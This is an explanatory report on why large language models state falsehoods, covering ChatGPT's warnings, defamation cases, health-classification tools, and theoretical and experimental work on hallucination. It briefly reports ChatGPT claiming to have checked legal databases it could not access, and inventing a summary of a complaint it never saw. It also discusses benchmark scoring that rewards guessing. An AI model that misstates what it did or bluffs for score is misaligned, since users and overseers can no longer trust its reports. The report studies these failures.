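# False statements by large language models about people, places and facts, and safeguards when they classify health information

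## What the warning covers, and what clinical-adjacent use means

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which words are likely to come next. ChatGPT, a chat service that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar to the public. In 2023 it carried the notice "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." Large language models now also sort health information, for instance by marking which patients' messages look urgent. A false sentence and a wrong label can have the same causes, but they cause harm in different ways.

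The best-dated record of the notice comes from a lawsuit. Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia after ChatGPT produced a false account of him. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* (2023) reproduces the screen as it looked on 3 May 2023, with the notice directly below the box where users type. Anyone logging in that day also had to click past a warning that the system "may occasionally generate misleading or incorrect information". OpenAI had an interest in making its warnings look prominent, but outside records agree on the notice's wording. The software developer Willison (2023) quoted the same notice on 30 May 2023 in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, and *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes it as a line of small type at the bottom of every chat.

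By March 2024 OpenAI had replaced the earlier warning. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, gives the new text as "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot drops AI can make mistakes alert by default* (2025) reported that the first sentence was still there in November 2025, and that Microsoft would hide a similar line in its own assistant because business customers found it annoying. One user's undated post on OpenAI's forum, *Users Need to Know When They're Doing Factual Research*, gives the second sentence as "Check important information". According to a March 2025 complaint by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb (2025), OpenAI's terms of use still contained the older phrase, warning of output that "does not accurately reflect real people, places, or facts".

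The new notice replaces the old one's list of error subjects with advice to the reader. Neither notice gives an error rate. Willison thought even the original badly understated the problem, since "may produce" suggests that errors are occasional. In his example, ChatGPT invented a court case in a chat with a lawyer, then wrote that it had double-checked the case in legal databases, which it could not access.

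In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Of those who answered a question about checking, roughly three quarters said they check its output at least some of the time. Respondents disliked general warnings about mistakes and responded better to guidance on checking results. These habits are self-reported and may not match what people do with a particular answer on a busy day.

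### How an answer can be fluent and unchecked

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a very large collection of text. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next word more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly.

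At this stage, a model's guess at the next word is judged only against the training text. *Caveat Lector* gives the example of a sentence that begins "The best thing about AI is its ability to...", where "learn", "predict" and "understand" would all be good guesses and "piglet" would not. If the training text contains a mistake, the model scores well by reproducing it. Even flawless text would leave a model producing some falsehoods, for statistical reasons.

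Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare candidate answers and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind more likely. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) presents this as one of the company's main efforts against hallucination, the usual word for a plausible falsehood that a model outputs as fact. OpenAI's expert witness added that it is "nearly impossible to predict and prevent" every such error.

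Rewarding the answers people prefer encourages truth only as far as people can recognise it. *Caveat Lector* cites a 2023 experiment by Kabir and colleagues on programming questions, in which participants preferred ChatGPT's answer to a human one about 35% of the time, and in 77% of those cases the preferred answer was wrong. Polite, textbook-style prose made errors hard to see. The study had only twelve participants and used a model that is now very old, so it is weak evidence of how often trained raters err today, but it does show that readers can prefer a wrong answer.

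When a user asks a question, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. No step checks the text against a record of facts. Because the model continues from what it has already written, later sentences tend to fit any early mistake. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less probable word. Helsedirektoratet's *Risks in large language models*, guidance from Norway's directorate of health, favours low values for medical uses because they give more precise and consistent answers. Low values do make answers more consistent, but if the most probable word is wrong, the model will mostly repeat the same mistake.

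Current assistants can do more than generate text word by word. OpenAI's help page *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* says that web search is now available to all its models by default, so an answer may draw on pages the model has just found. Giving a model documents in this way is called retrieval. The documents provide something to check against, but the model still generates its statements about them word by word, and the help page still warns that ChatGPT can sound confident when it is wrong.

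### Errors about the world, about a document, and about the date

People use "hallucination" loosely, and it helps to ask what a given statement is wrong about.

Large language models sometimes make false statements about the world. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen of Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was, it responded that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. He has never faced any criminal charge. In the complaint it filed for him, noyb points out that the story also correctly included his home town and that he has three sons. Such mixtures of true and false details are harder to dismiss than pure nonsense. The National Academy of Medicine's *Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* (2025) gives a milder case, in which a query about tick behaviour returned a reference to a nonexistent scientific paper attributed to known experts.

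Other statements contradict a document the user supplied, as when a summary of a discharge letter gives the wrong dose. Anyone with the letter can catch this error without medical knowledge. Lawyers and computer scientists call it a closed-domain hallucination. According to the news site The Decoder, OpenAI's researchers use "intrinsic" for an answer that contradicts the prompt. Helsedirektoratet has a related category for information that a model misreads or puts in the wrong context. It lists the omission of critical facts separately. Omission is a distinct problem because a summary can leave out a penicillin allergy without containing a false sentence.

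The Walters case shows how easily a reader can mistake the first sort of error for the second. By OpenAI's account, the journalist Frederick Riehl pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat and supplied only a web link. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after further prompting it produced a "summary" in which Walters was accused of embezzlement. The real complaint was against the attorney general of Washington State. The model never had the text, so it could not have contradicted it. Instead, it generated a falsehood about the world in the form of a summary, and someone who read only the output could not have told the difference.

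An outdated statement is one that used to be true. Training data stop at a certain date, the knowledge cutoff, and the model Riehl used had little data on events after 2021. Helsedirektoratet adds that older medical writing outweighs newer writing in the training data, so a model may favour superseded practice even when the data include the current guideline. Retrieval is the natural remedy, provided the search finds the current version.

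A lie requires somebody who means to deceive. Sorich, Menz and Hopkins (2024), in *Quality and safety of artificial intelligence generated health information*, distinguish a model's inadvertent errors from disinformation, which people use the model to produce on purpose. The two need different defences, because better factual recall does not stop a person who wants false text. Willison, in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, defended the word "lie", arguing that new users understand it immediately and that debates about intent delay the warning. The word may be right as a slogan, but it would mislead as a description of how the story about Holmen arose, because ordinary next-word prediction accounts for the story without any motive.

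### Three tools that sort health information

Health-related classification means assigning health text or a health case to a category, such as a diagnosis code or a level of urgency. Much of it happens outside the consulting room. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *A Risk Taxonomy and Reflection Tool for Large Language Model Adoption* that language models are already used in public health monitoring and health record systems, and that public health involves social workers, researchers and community planners as well as clinicians. "Clinical-adjacent use" here means use that handles health information and can influence care but is not itself a clinician's diagnosis or treatment. This is a working definition, and the law has its own tests for what counts as a medical device.

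Three imaginary but ordinary tools will make this concrete.

A research group might use a model to mark posts on a patient forum that describe a side effect of a drug. The researchers act on the total number of marked posts, so one wrong label hardly matters. But if the errors are mostly in one direction, the group may report a side effect that doesn't exist or miss one that does, and prescribers may eventually read the result.

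A clinic might use a model to rank patients' incoming messages by urgency, with a nurse working down the list. A single wrong label can then affect a patient within hours. If the model ranks a message about chest pain below a dozen requests for repeat prescriptions, the patient with chest pain waits. If it ranks routine messages as urgent, it wastes the nurse's time, and after enough false alarms the nurse may stop taking urgent rankings seriously.

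A hospital might use a model to read clinical notes and assign the codes that go to the insurer. Billing staff act on those codes, and the immediate cost of a mistake is a rejected claim or an overpayment that the hospital has to return. But the code also stays in the patient's record. Two years later, when nobody remembers that a model assigned it, a doctor who sees a code for diabetes may take it for a diagnosis.

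All the errors described above can affect these labels. A model that has learned false information about a drug will misread the forum post that mentions it. The coding tool may assign a code for pneumonia to a note that rules pneumonia out, or use a code that is no longer on the official list. Somebody could also plant invented posts on the forum, which would deceive the researchers even if the tool labeled every post correctly.

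*Caveat Lector* observes that traditional machine learning had little need for the idea of hallucination, because a program that picks from a fixed list can only be right or wrong, and its errors can be counted. Classification keeps this advantage over free text only while the model keeps to the list and people judge the label alone. A language model can also write a persuasive reason for a wrong label, which again leaves the reader with a convincing false statement.

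### Measuring whether the labels are right

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a classifier flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged items that are true cases, and it depends heavily on how common true cases are.

Suppose the nurse's tool reads 1,000 messages, of which 20 are urgent, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. It finds 18 of the 20 urgent messages. It also flags 49 of the 980 others, so only 18 of its 67 flags, about 27%, are right. If 200 of the 1,000 messages were urgent, about 82% of its flags would be right. A developer who tests on a sample with many emergencies can therefore report a higher share of correct flags than a clinic will see when urgent messages are rarer.

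A tool is calibrated if its stated probabilities match outcomes. For example, about 80% of the messages it gives an 80% chance of being urgent should turn out to be urgent. A calibrated tool isn't necessarily useful. If 20 of the 1,000 messages are urgent, a tool that gives every message a 2% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the urgent ones. Abstention means declining to assign a label, for example by passing the message to a person. A tool can look very accurate by abstaining on every difficult message, so its accuracy means little unless we also know what share of messages it declined.

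All these measures need a correct answer to compare with. Billing codes have written rules, but for urgency there may be only the opinions of two nurses, who sometimes disagree. When they do, part of the measured "error" comes from the reference answers rather than the model.

Several kinds of evidence bear on false statements and wrong labels, and each shows something different. Mathematical arguments can prove that certain errors must occur under stated assumptions, but they do not give an error rate for any product. Laboratory experiments, in which researchers control the text a model is given, can trace where a false statement came from. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers, give error rates only for the questions they include. Court files record what happened to people, but only to those who complained. Studies of health classifiers often use stored records,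 whereas trials, live monitoring and injury reports can show what happens once patients and staff act on the output. Tests of safeguards compare results with and without a particular check. The law determines who must carry out which checks, but only the other kinds of evidence can show whether those checks work.

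## Theory of why accurate training text still yields false statements

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves, under explicit assumptions, that a base model would generate some false statements even if its training text contained no errors. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues), in April 2026.

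A model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no false statements, and neither does one that only repeats passages from an error-free corpus. But both are bad at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the kind of text the corpus came from, including text the corpus lacks. Kalai and colleagues therefore had to prove that a model which does this task well will make errors.

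### Generating true statements and recognising them

The theory starts from the set of all plausible statements, which leaves out gibberish, and divides it into valid statements, V, and errors, E. "I don't know" counts as valid. The model's error rate is the probability that its output falls in E.

Next they define a classification problem called Is-It-Valid. Half the test items are statements drawn from the same source as the training text, so they are all valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E, each with the same chance. The task is to label every item as valid or not. A language model can serve as the classifier without further training, because it already assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of items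 that this rule gets wrong is the misclassification rate, and it limits how accurate the model's own output can be:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The term δ (delta) measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to all statements above the threshold and their total probability in the source of the training text.

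The factor of two comes from comparing the misclassified share of the test with the probability that the model generates a false statement. Each false statement above the threshold makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. Below the threshold, the mistakes are valid statements that the rule rejects. Suppose these make up 30% of the source text, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also assigns a total probability of 30% to everything below the threshold. Valid statements account for very little of this, since each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore go to false statements, which is about twice the 15%.

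A birthday that appears nowhere in the training text illustrates the bound. A model that must name a date has no information about which is correct, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule rejects every date. It classifies the false half of the test correctly but not the true half, for a misclassification rate of 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

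### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The bound would not constrain a base model if δ were large, so the argument depends on pretraining keeping δ small. Pretraining usually minimizes cross-entropy loss, the average of −log(probability) over the training text, which is low when the model gives that text a high probability.

If we multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a number s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the rate at which the loss changes with s has magnitude δ at s = 1. Raising s slightly would reduce the loss if the model gave those statements too little total probability, and lowering it slightly would reduce the loss if the model gave them too much. So δ must be zero when no small adjustment can reduce the loss.

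This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment and that training gets close to a point of that sort. Both are plausible for large networks, and there is some direct evidence. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which show that the base model was well calibrated and became much less so after reinforcement learning.

A δ of zero is an easy standard to meet. A model that gives every statement the same probability meets it while containing no information. The standard is also weaker than ordinary calibration, because it applies at only one threshold. This weakness makes the result harder to avoid. On facts that nobody could work out from the training text, a base model that made no errors would have to fail even this standard, and pretraining would push its δ back towards zero.

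### Birthdays and other facts without a pattern

The misclassification rate is low for things like spelling, where rules learned from some words carry over to others, but high for facts that have to be learned one at a time. Kalai and colleagues model these as "arbitrary facts". Each question has one correct answer, picked at random from a fixed list, and no answer gives any information about another. The training text sometimes answers a question and sometimes has "I don't know" instead.

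The key quantity is the singleton rate, sr: the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method produces a model for which

error rate ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

Facts that appear only once matter because they indicate how much is missing from the training data. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them are the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a new species is roughly 20%. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. In the same way, the singleton rate estimates how often the next answered question will be one that the training data never answered.

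The correct answer to such a question cannot have affected training, so nothing in the model depends on it, and the proof can treat the answer as if someone picked it after training finished. Any rule for telling valid answers from errors will then be wrong on about half of the unseen questions. Multiplying this error rate by the factor of two gives the full share of questions missing from training.

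The theorem guarantees errors on facts the model never saw, not on singletons, which are facts that appear exactly once in the training data. The paper's illustration blurs this distinction by stating that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, base models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The illustration also counts facts, whereas the definition counts training examples, so under the definition a birthday mentioned a thousand times counts a thousand times as much as one mentioned once. Real models may well get singletons wrong too, because a model can store a rare fact and still fail to recall it, but experiments would have to test this.

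Suppose 100 million training examples are about birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of a particular person's birthday. The singleton rate, which is the share of examples that are the only mention, is then 20%. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates. The second column of figures uses the same rate but only one million examples.

| | 100 million examples | 1 million examples |
|---|---|---|
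| Singleton rate | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Less 2/364 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Less (35 + 6 ln N)/√N | 1.5% | 11.8% |
| Lowest possible error rate, before subtracting δ | about 18% | about 8% |

The deduction is larger for the small corpus because a small sample gives a less reliable estimate of what is missing. This lowers the minimum error rate that the proof can guarantee, but it doesn't mean that a model trained on less text makes fewer errors. Below roughly 300,000 examples, the guaranteed minimum falls below zero, so the theorem no longer shows that the model must make any errors.

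Kalai and colleagues also show that the bound is nearly as high as it could be. They describe a perfectly calibrated model that memorises every answer it has seen and picks at random when it answers an unseen question. With 100 million examples, this model's error rate is at most about 20.1%, again with 99% probability. The lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve with a corpus that large is therefore between 18% and 20.1%.

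Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not fix this, because the theorem holds however much of it the text contains. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves. A model that matches their writing will abstain about as often as they do, which has little to do with which facts the model lacks.

### Errors that have other causes

Some errors arise even when the facts are plentiful, because the model represents the task badly. For questions with one correct answer among at least C choices, and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a version of the bound without δ:

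error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

Here opt is the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the given type can achieve. Their example is the trigram model, which was common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicts each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can use only "out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. With two choices and an opt of 1/2, it must be wrong at least half the time. A triage tool that must label each message urgent or routine also has two choices. If the words that determine the label are lost before they reach the model, more training text will not help.

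Current models have milder versions of the problem. They process text in chunks called tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 receives the word DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. When asked how many Ds the word contains, it answered "2" or "3" in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly answered "1".

An article usually gets mentioned in many places, such as its authors' web pages and other articles, so few references should be singletons. Yet models have often invented references. In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues suggest that poor representation could also explain these errors, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database.

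Prompts that differ a lot from the training text are another source of error. The 2025 paper's example is the question of whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, which a model may answer incorrectly if it has mostly seen ordinary comparisons of weight. A health classifier could have the same difficulty with patients' slang if most of its training text was formal medical writing. Some tasks are also too hard to compute. Nobody has an efficient way to decrypt a securely encrypted message without the key, so a model that offers a decryption will almost always be wrong.

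Models also copy errors from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues don't give a theorem for these errors, but they note that post-training has reduced some of them, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could in principle remove most remaining guesses by making the model abstain when it is unlikely to be right, but it has not fully done so. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

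Their explanation is the way people score benchmarks. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore averages 0.1 points by answering and none by abstaining. Whatever the probabilities are, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is also true for models with web search when the search doesn't settle the question.

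Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which an unhelpful response gets 3 or 4 and a fair response with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so a model may still do better by making something up. The *Nature* version of their paper compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini still had slightly higher accuracy.

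The argument about scores is logically sound, but the step from scores to models is more of a conjecture. Developers use benchmark results to choose between training methods and model versions, so it is reasonable to think that they select versions prone to guessing. But neither version of the paper reports an experiment in which different marking led to a differently trained model. The raters who compare answers during post-training may also favour confident ones, and changing the benchmarks would not affect that.

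The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If q is the model's probability of being right, the expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

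which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for t = 0.75 it is 3 and for t = 0.9 it is 9. (The September 2025 text misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which would really correspond to a threshold of two thirds. The *Nature* version has the correct figure.) A model that is 80% likely to be right should answer when t is 0.75, for an expected 0.2 points, and abstain when t is 0.9, since answering would lose it a whole point on average.

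In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested this on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA with four leading models from late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's plain answers with its answers under a simple check, in which the model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Under ordinary marking, all four models scored lower with the check. Gemini's accuracy dropped from 71% to 61% and Grok's from 49% to 36%, although both made fewer errors. With a stated penalty of 1 point, the check raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

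The check also improved every score when the penalty applied but the question did not mention it, so the penalty does not have to be stated for caution to raise scores. Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score without the check from 0.05 to 0.18, which suggests that the model can adjust to the stakes at least somewhat. However, none of the four models adjusted nearly enough. At stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

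The paper acknowledges that users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question and that the scheme counts all errors as equally bad. A nurse reviewing patients' messages would much rather check a false alarm than miss an emergency, and a single value of t can't represent that preference.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several researchers have argued that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, base their argument on computability theory, which studies what computer programs can and cannot do. They treat a language model as a program that returns one output for each input, and the truth as a function that gives the one correct output for each input. They say a model hallucinates if, however much it is trained, it gives an incorrect output for at least one input.

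The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Each model in some list gets a number, with each stage of a model's training counted separately, and each possible question gets a number too. The correct answer to question 1 is then defined to differ from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 to differ from model 2's, and so on down the list, so every model is wrong at least once. Every model is wrong infinitely often if the correct answer to each question is instead defined to differ from the answers of all models whose numbers are no higher than the question's. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every question after it.

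The proof is correct, but it has little to do with people, places or illnesses. It shows that every model gets some possible truth wrong, by constructing that truth to differ from the model's output. The same argument applies to every computer program, including a pocket calculator and hospital software that checks drug doses against a fixed table. Xu and colleagues conclude that language models should not make safety-critical decisions without aids such as human control. This may be good advice, but the theorem gives it little support because it applies equally to the dose-checking software.

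They do give more practical examples. One is listing every string of n characters from a two-letter alphabet. For n = 50 there are more than a million billion such strings, so any model with a realistic time limit must fail. They also acknowledge that their work does not explain errors on problems within a model's computing power. Almost every error that matters for a health label is of that kind.

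Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem and prove a slightly stronger form of it in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, but they object that it counts questions instead of weighting them by how often people ask them. If users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time and so on, a model could be wrong about every question after the twentieth, which is infinitely many, and a user would still meet an error less than once in a million questions.

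Suzuki and colleagues then prove that, with enough accurate training data, the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. The model in their proof memorises questions and answers and returns a blank for anything else. Their formula gives an impractical data requirement of more than 10^30 examples for questions of up to 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet. They do not recommend the model for real use. They use it to make the logical point that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause is in the data or the algorithm and not in computability.

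Kalai and colleagues give a simpler counterexample to the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A system never hallucinates if it answers from a calculator and a database of questions with known answers, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also rejects the claim, because models can abstain when uncertain.

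Much of the dispute depends on whether abstaining counts as an error. *Hallucination is Inevitable* formally defines any output other than the one correct output as a hallucination, so abstaining counts. But Xu and colleagues concede in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model with access to outside knowledge. Hallucination in the ordinary sense of a plausible falsehood is therefore avoidable, but avoiding it makes the system less useful, sometimes much less. The database, for example, cannot answer anything that its builders did not put in.

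### Saying something new

The theorems about base models depend on calibration, but Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that, under certain assumptions, a model that produces new statements cannot avoid errors by giving up calibration. They use "innovation" for any tendency of a model to generate statements that are not in its training data.

If everything in the training data is true, a false statement has to be new, so a model that hallucinates must innovate. The argument in the other direction relies on the assumptions that there are at most K true statements altogether, far fewer than the number of unseen statements, |U|, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The chance that any particular new statement is true is then at most K/|U|, so a model that innovates at all will hallucinate with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|.

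With a million true statements and a billion unseen ones, that probability is 99.9%. Another of their bounds implies that, with the same numbers, there is a 95% probability that at least 98% of the model's new output is false. Neither result depends on calibration. The size of the corpus doesn't matter in itself either, because more training text might reduce how often a model says something new but doesn't make the new statements true. Das and Srivastava extend this to retrieval by treating the documents a system can search as part of its training data, though the system can still go beyond those documents.

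These results depend on the assumption that a new statement is no more likely to be true than any other. The framework ignores what statements mean and counts as a "fact" any sentence that the source of the training text might have produced. If the training text contains "Metformin treats type 2 diabetes", then "Doctors treat type 2 diabetes with metformin" counts as new, and the theory gives it the same tiny chance of being true as any random claim. Das and Srivastava do consider a looser measure that ignores close paraphrases, and a version of the theorem in which some unseen statements are moderately more likely to be true than others.

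The experiments were small. They used simple models, which predict each word from a few preceding words, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. People and four language models then judged whether the output could be a review. The share of output they rejected closely followed the share that was new. But the judges assessed whether a text looked like a review, not whether its statements were true.

### Where unseen facts do follow patterns

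Kalai and colleagues similarly assume that, for arbitrary facts, no answer gives a clue to any other. They also assume that the training text is free of errors, that there is only one way to state each fact and that users' questions resemble those in the training data. They expect the error rate to be higher when these conditions don't hold in practice. Patterns lower the error rate, because they let a model be right about things it has never seen.

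Medicine has many facts of both kinds. The names of many drugs for high blood pressure end in "-pril", and a model that has learned this can correctly classify a new drug with that ending without having read about it. The date a regulator approved the drug follows no such rule. Many signs of urgency also recur throughout medical writing, so a tool that ranks patients' messages by urgency relies mostly on patterns, and the singleton theorem sets no useful minimum on its errors. But whether a particular patient is allergic to penicillin is nearly arbitrary, and unless the tool has that patient's record, any answer it gives is a guess.

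## Experiments on how models store, lose and invent facts

The singleton theorem concerns facts missing from the training text. It does not explain why a model misstates a fact that the text did contain, or what happens inside the model when it makes something up. To find out, researchers have created their own training texts, asked a model many different questions about the same fact, and altered the internal states of running models.

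### Repeating facts on purpose

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier version of the theorem on facts from the film database IMDb. Each fact was a list of six items: an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They drew 10,000 facts for each training set, varied how often facts repeated, and trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. Each model then generated 10,000 lists, and any list that was not a true film fact counted as a hallucination.

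As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate can be lower than that share because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which also rose. Some errors probably come from the bigram design rather than from missing facts. For instance, after "drama", a bigram model can pick any year that followed "drama" in its training data, even one that belongs to a different film.

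Miao and Kearns then took trained models and counted a random subset of the training facts one extra time. In some cases, repeating 312 facts, about 6% of the corpus, halved the hallucination rate. The repetition added no information, but it made the models more likely to generate the repeated facts and so less likely to generate the improbable combinations where falsehoods are common. Repeating every fact equally had no effect, because it returned the probabilities to their original values.

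Neural networks gave more mixed results. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned four older language models, training them further on invented biographies. In T5-small, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucination, and only early repetition reduced it, by 8 to 10%. Most current chat models share GPT-2's basic design, so 8 to 10% is probably a better estimate for them than 40%.

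The method also has drawbacks. It is designed to worsen calibration by making the model overconfident about the repeated facts. That would be a problem for a tool that passes a patient's message to a nurse only when its stated confidence is low. In T5-small, accuracy on direct questions levelled off after the repetition, whereas under ordinary training it kept improving slowly while hallucination stayed high. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. Developers usually remove duplicates from training text partly to help models learn general rules, and Miao and Kearns did not test whether repetition makes this harder.

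### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

When a model gets a fact from its training text wrong, it may never have encoded the fact in its parameters, or it may have encoded it but fail to recall it when asked. An ordinary benchmark counts both as wrong answers. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a way to distinguish them without access to the model's parameters.

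They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether the model had encoded a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it finish the sentence. In a second version, they replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. If the model got more than half of its gradable responses right in either version, they counted the fact as encoded.

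To test recall, Calderon and colleagues removed the passage and asked four questions, each worded differently. Two went in the same direction as the article (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?). To pass, the model had to get more than half of its responses right on each question. They tested 13 models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and collected over four million responses.

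The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall 25 to 33% of them. In models built to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. This still left the strongest models unable to recall 11 to 12% of all facts. The main difference in larger models is that they store more of the facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors.

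Facts from little-read articles were much harder to recall than those from popular articles, although the models had encoded nearly as many of them. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Among encoded facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reverse questions were also harder for nearly all the models, except when Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers. The link between the band and the club was therefore available in both directions, even when the model could not produce the band's name unaided.

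Part of the gap arises because the recall test is stricter. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but it counts as recalled only if the model passes all four questions. A model with an independent 92% chance of passing each recall question would fail the recall test on 28% of facts. Results on the same fact are related, so the actual effect is smaller. Strictness can't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5 recalled only 83% of encoded facts even on the direct questions, against 74% on the reverse ones. The encoding figure may also be somewhat too high. Calderon and colleagues filtered out answers that were easy to guess, but a hundred words of context could still reveal some.

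In GPT-5.2, over 70% of the errors on facts of this kind were failures to recall a fact that the model had encoded, and the proportion was higher in stronger models. This contradicts the usual view that a false answer means the model lacks the fact. But Wikipedia is an unusual source, because developers are likely to favour it when they choose training text, and even its least-read articles are about things that somebody thought worth an article. A private person's birthday may appear on no web page, and these experiments do not weaken the singleton theorem for such facts. Reasoning recovered only 5 to 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded, presumably by inference or lucky guesses.

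A common side effect of a widely used drug appears in many texts, so a model that misses it may recall it after reasoning first or when the question is rephrased. These steps won't help with an individual patient's allergies.

*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise names, found that refusals to answer were common for groups of little-known people and close to zero for famous ones. Some models refused often, while others produced a confident biography every time.

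### Internal signals that a name is familiar

Whether a model declines to answer or invents a fact depends partly on something researchers can see inside it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then examined the model's internal state just after it processed the name.

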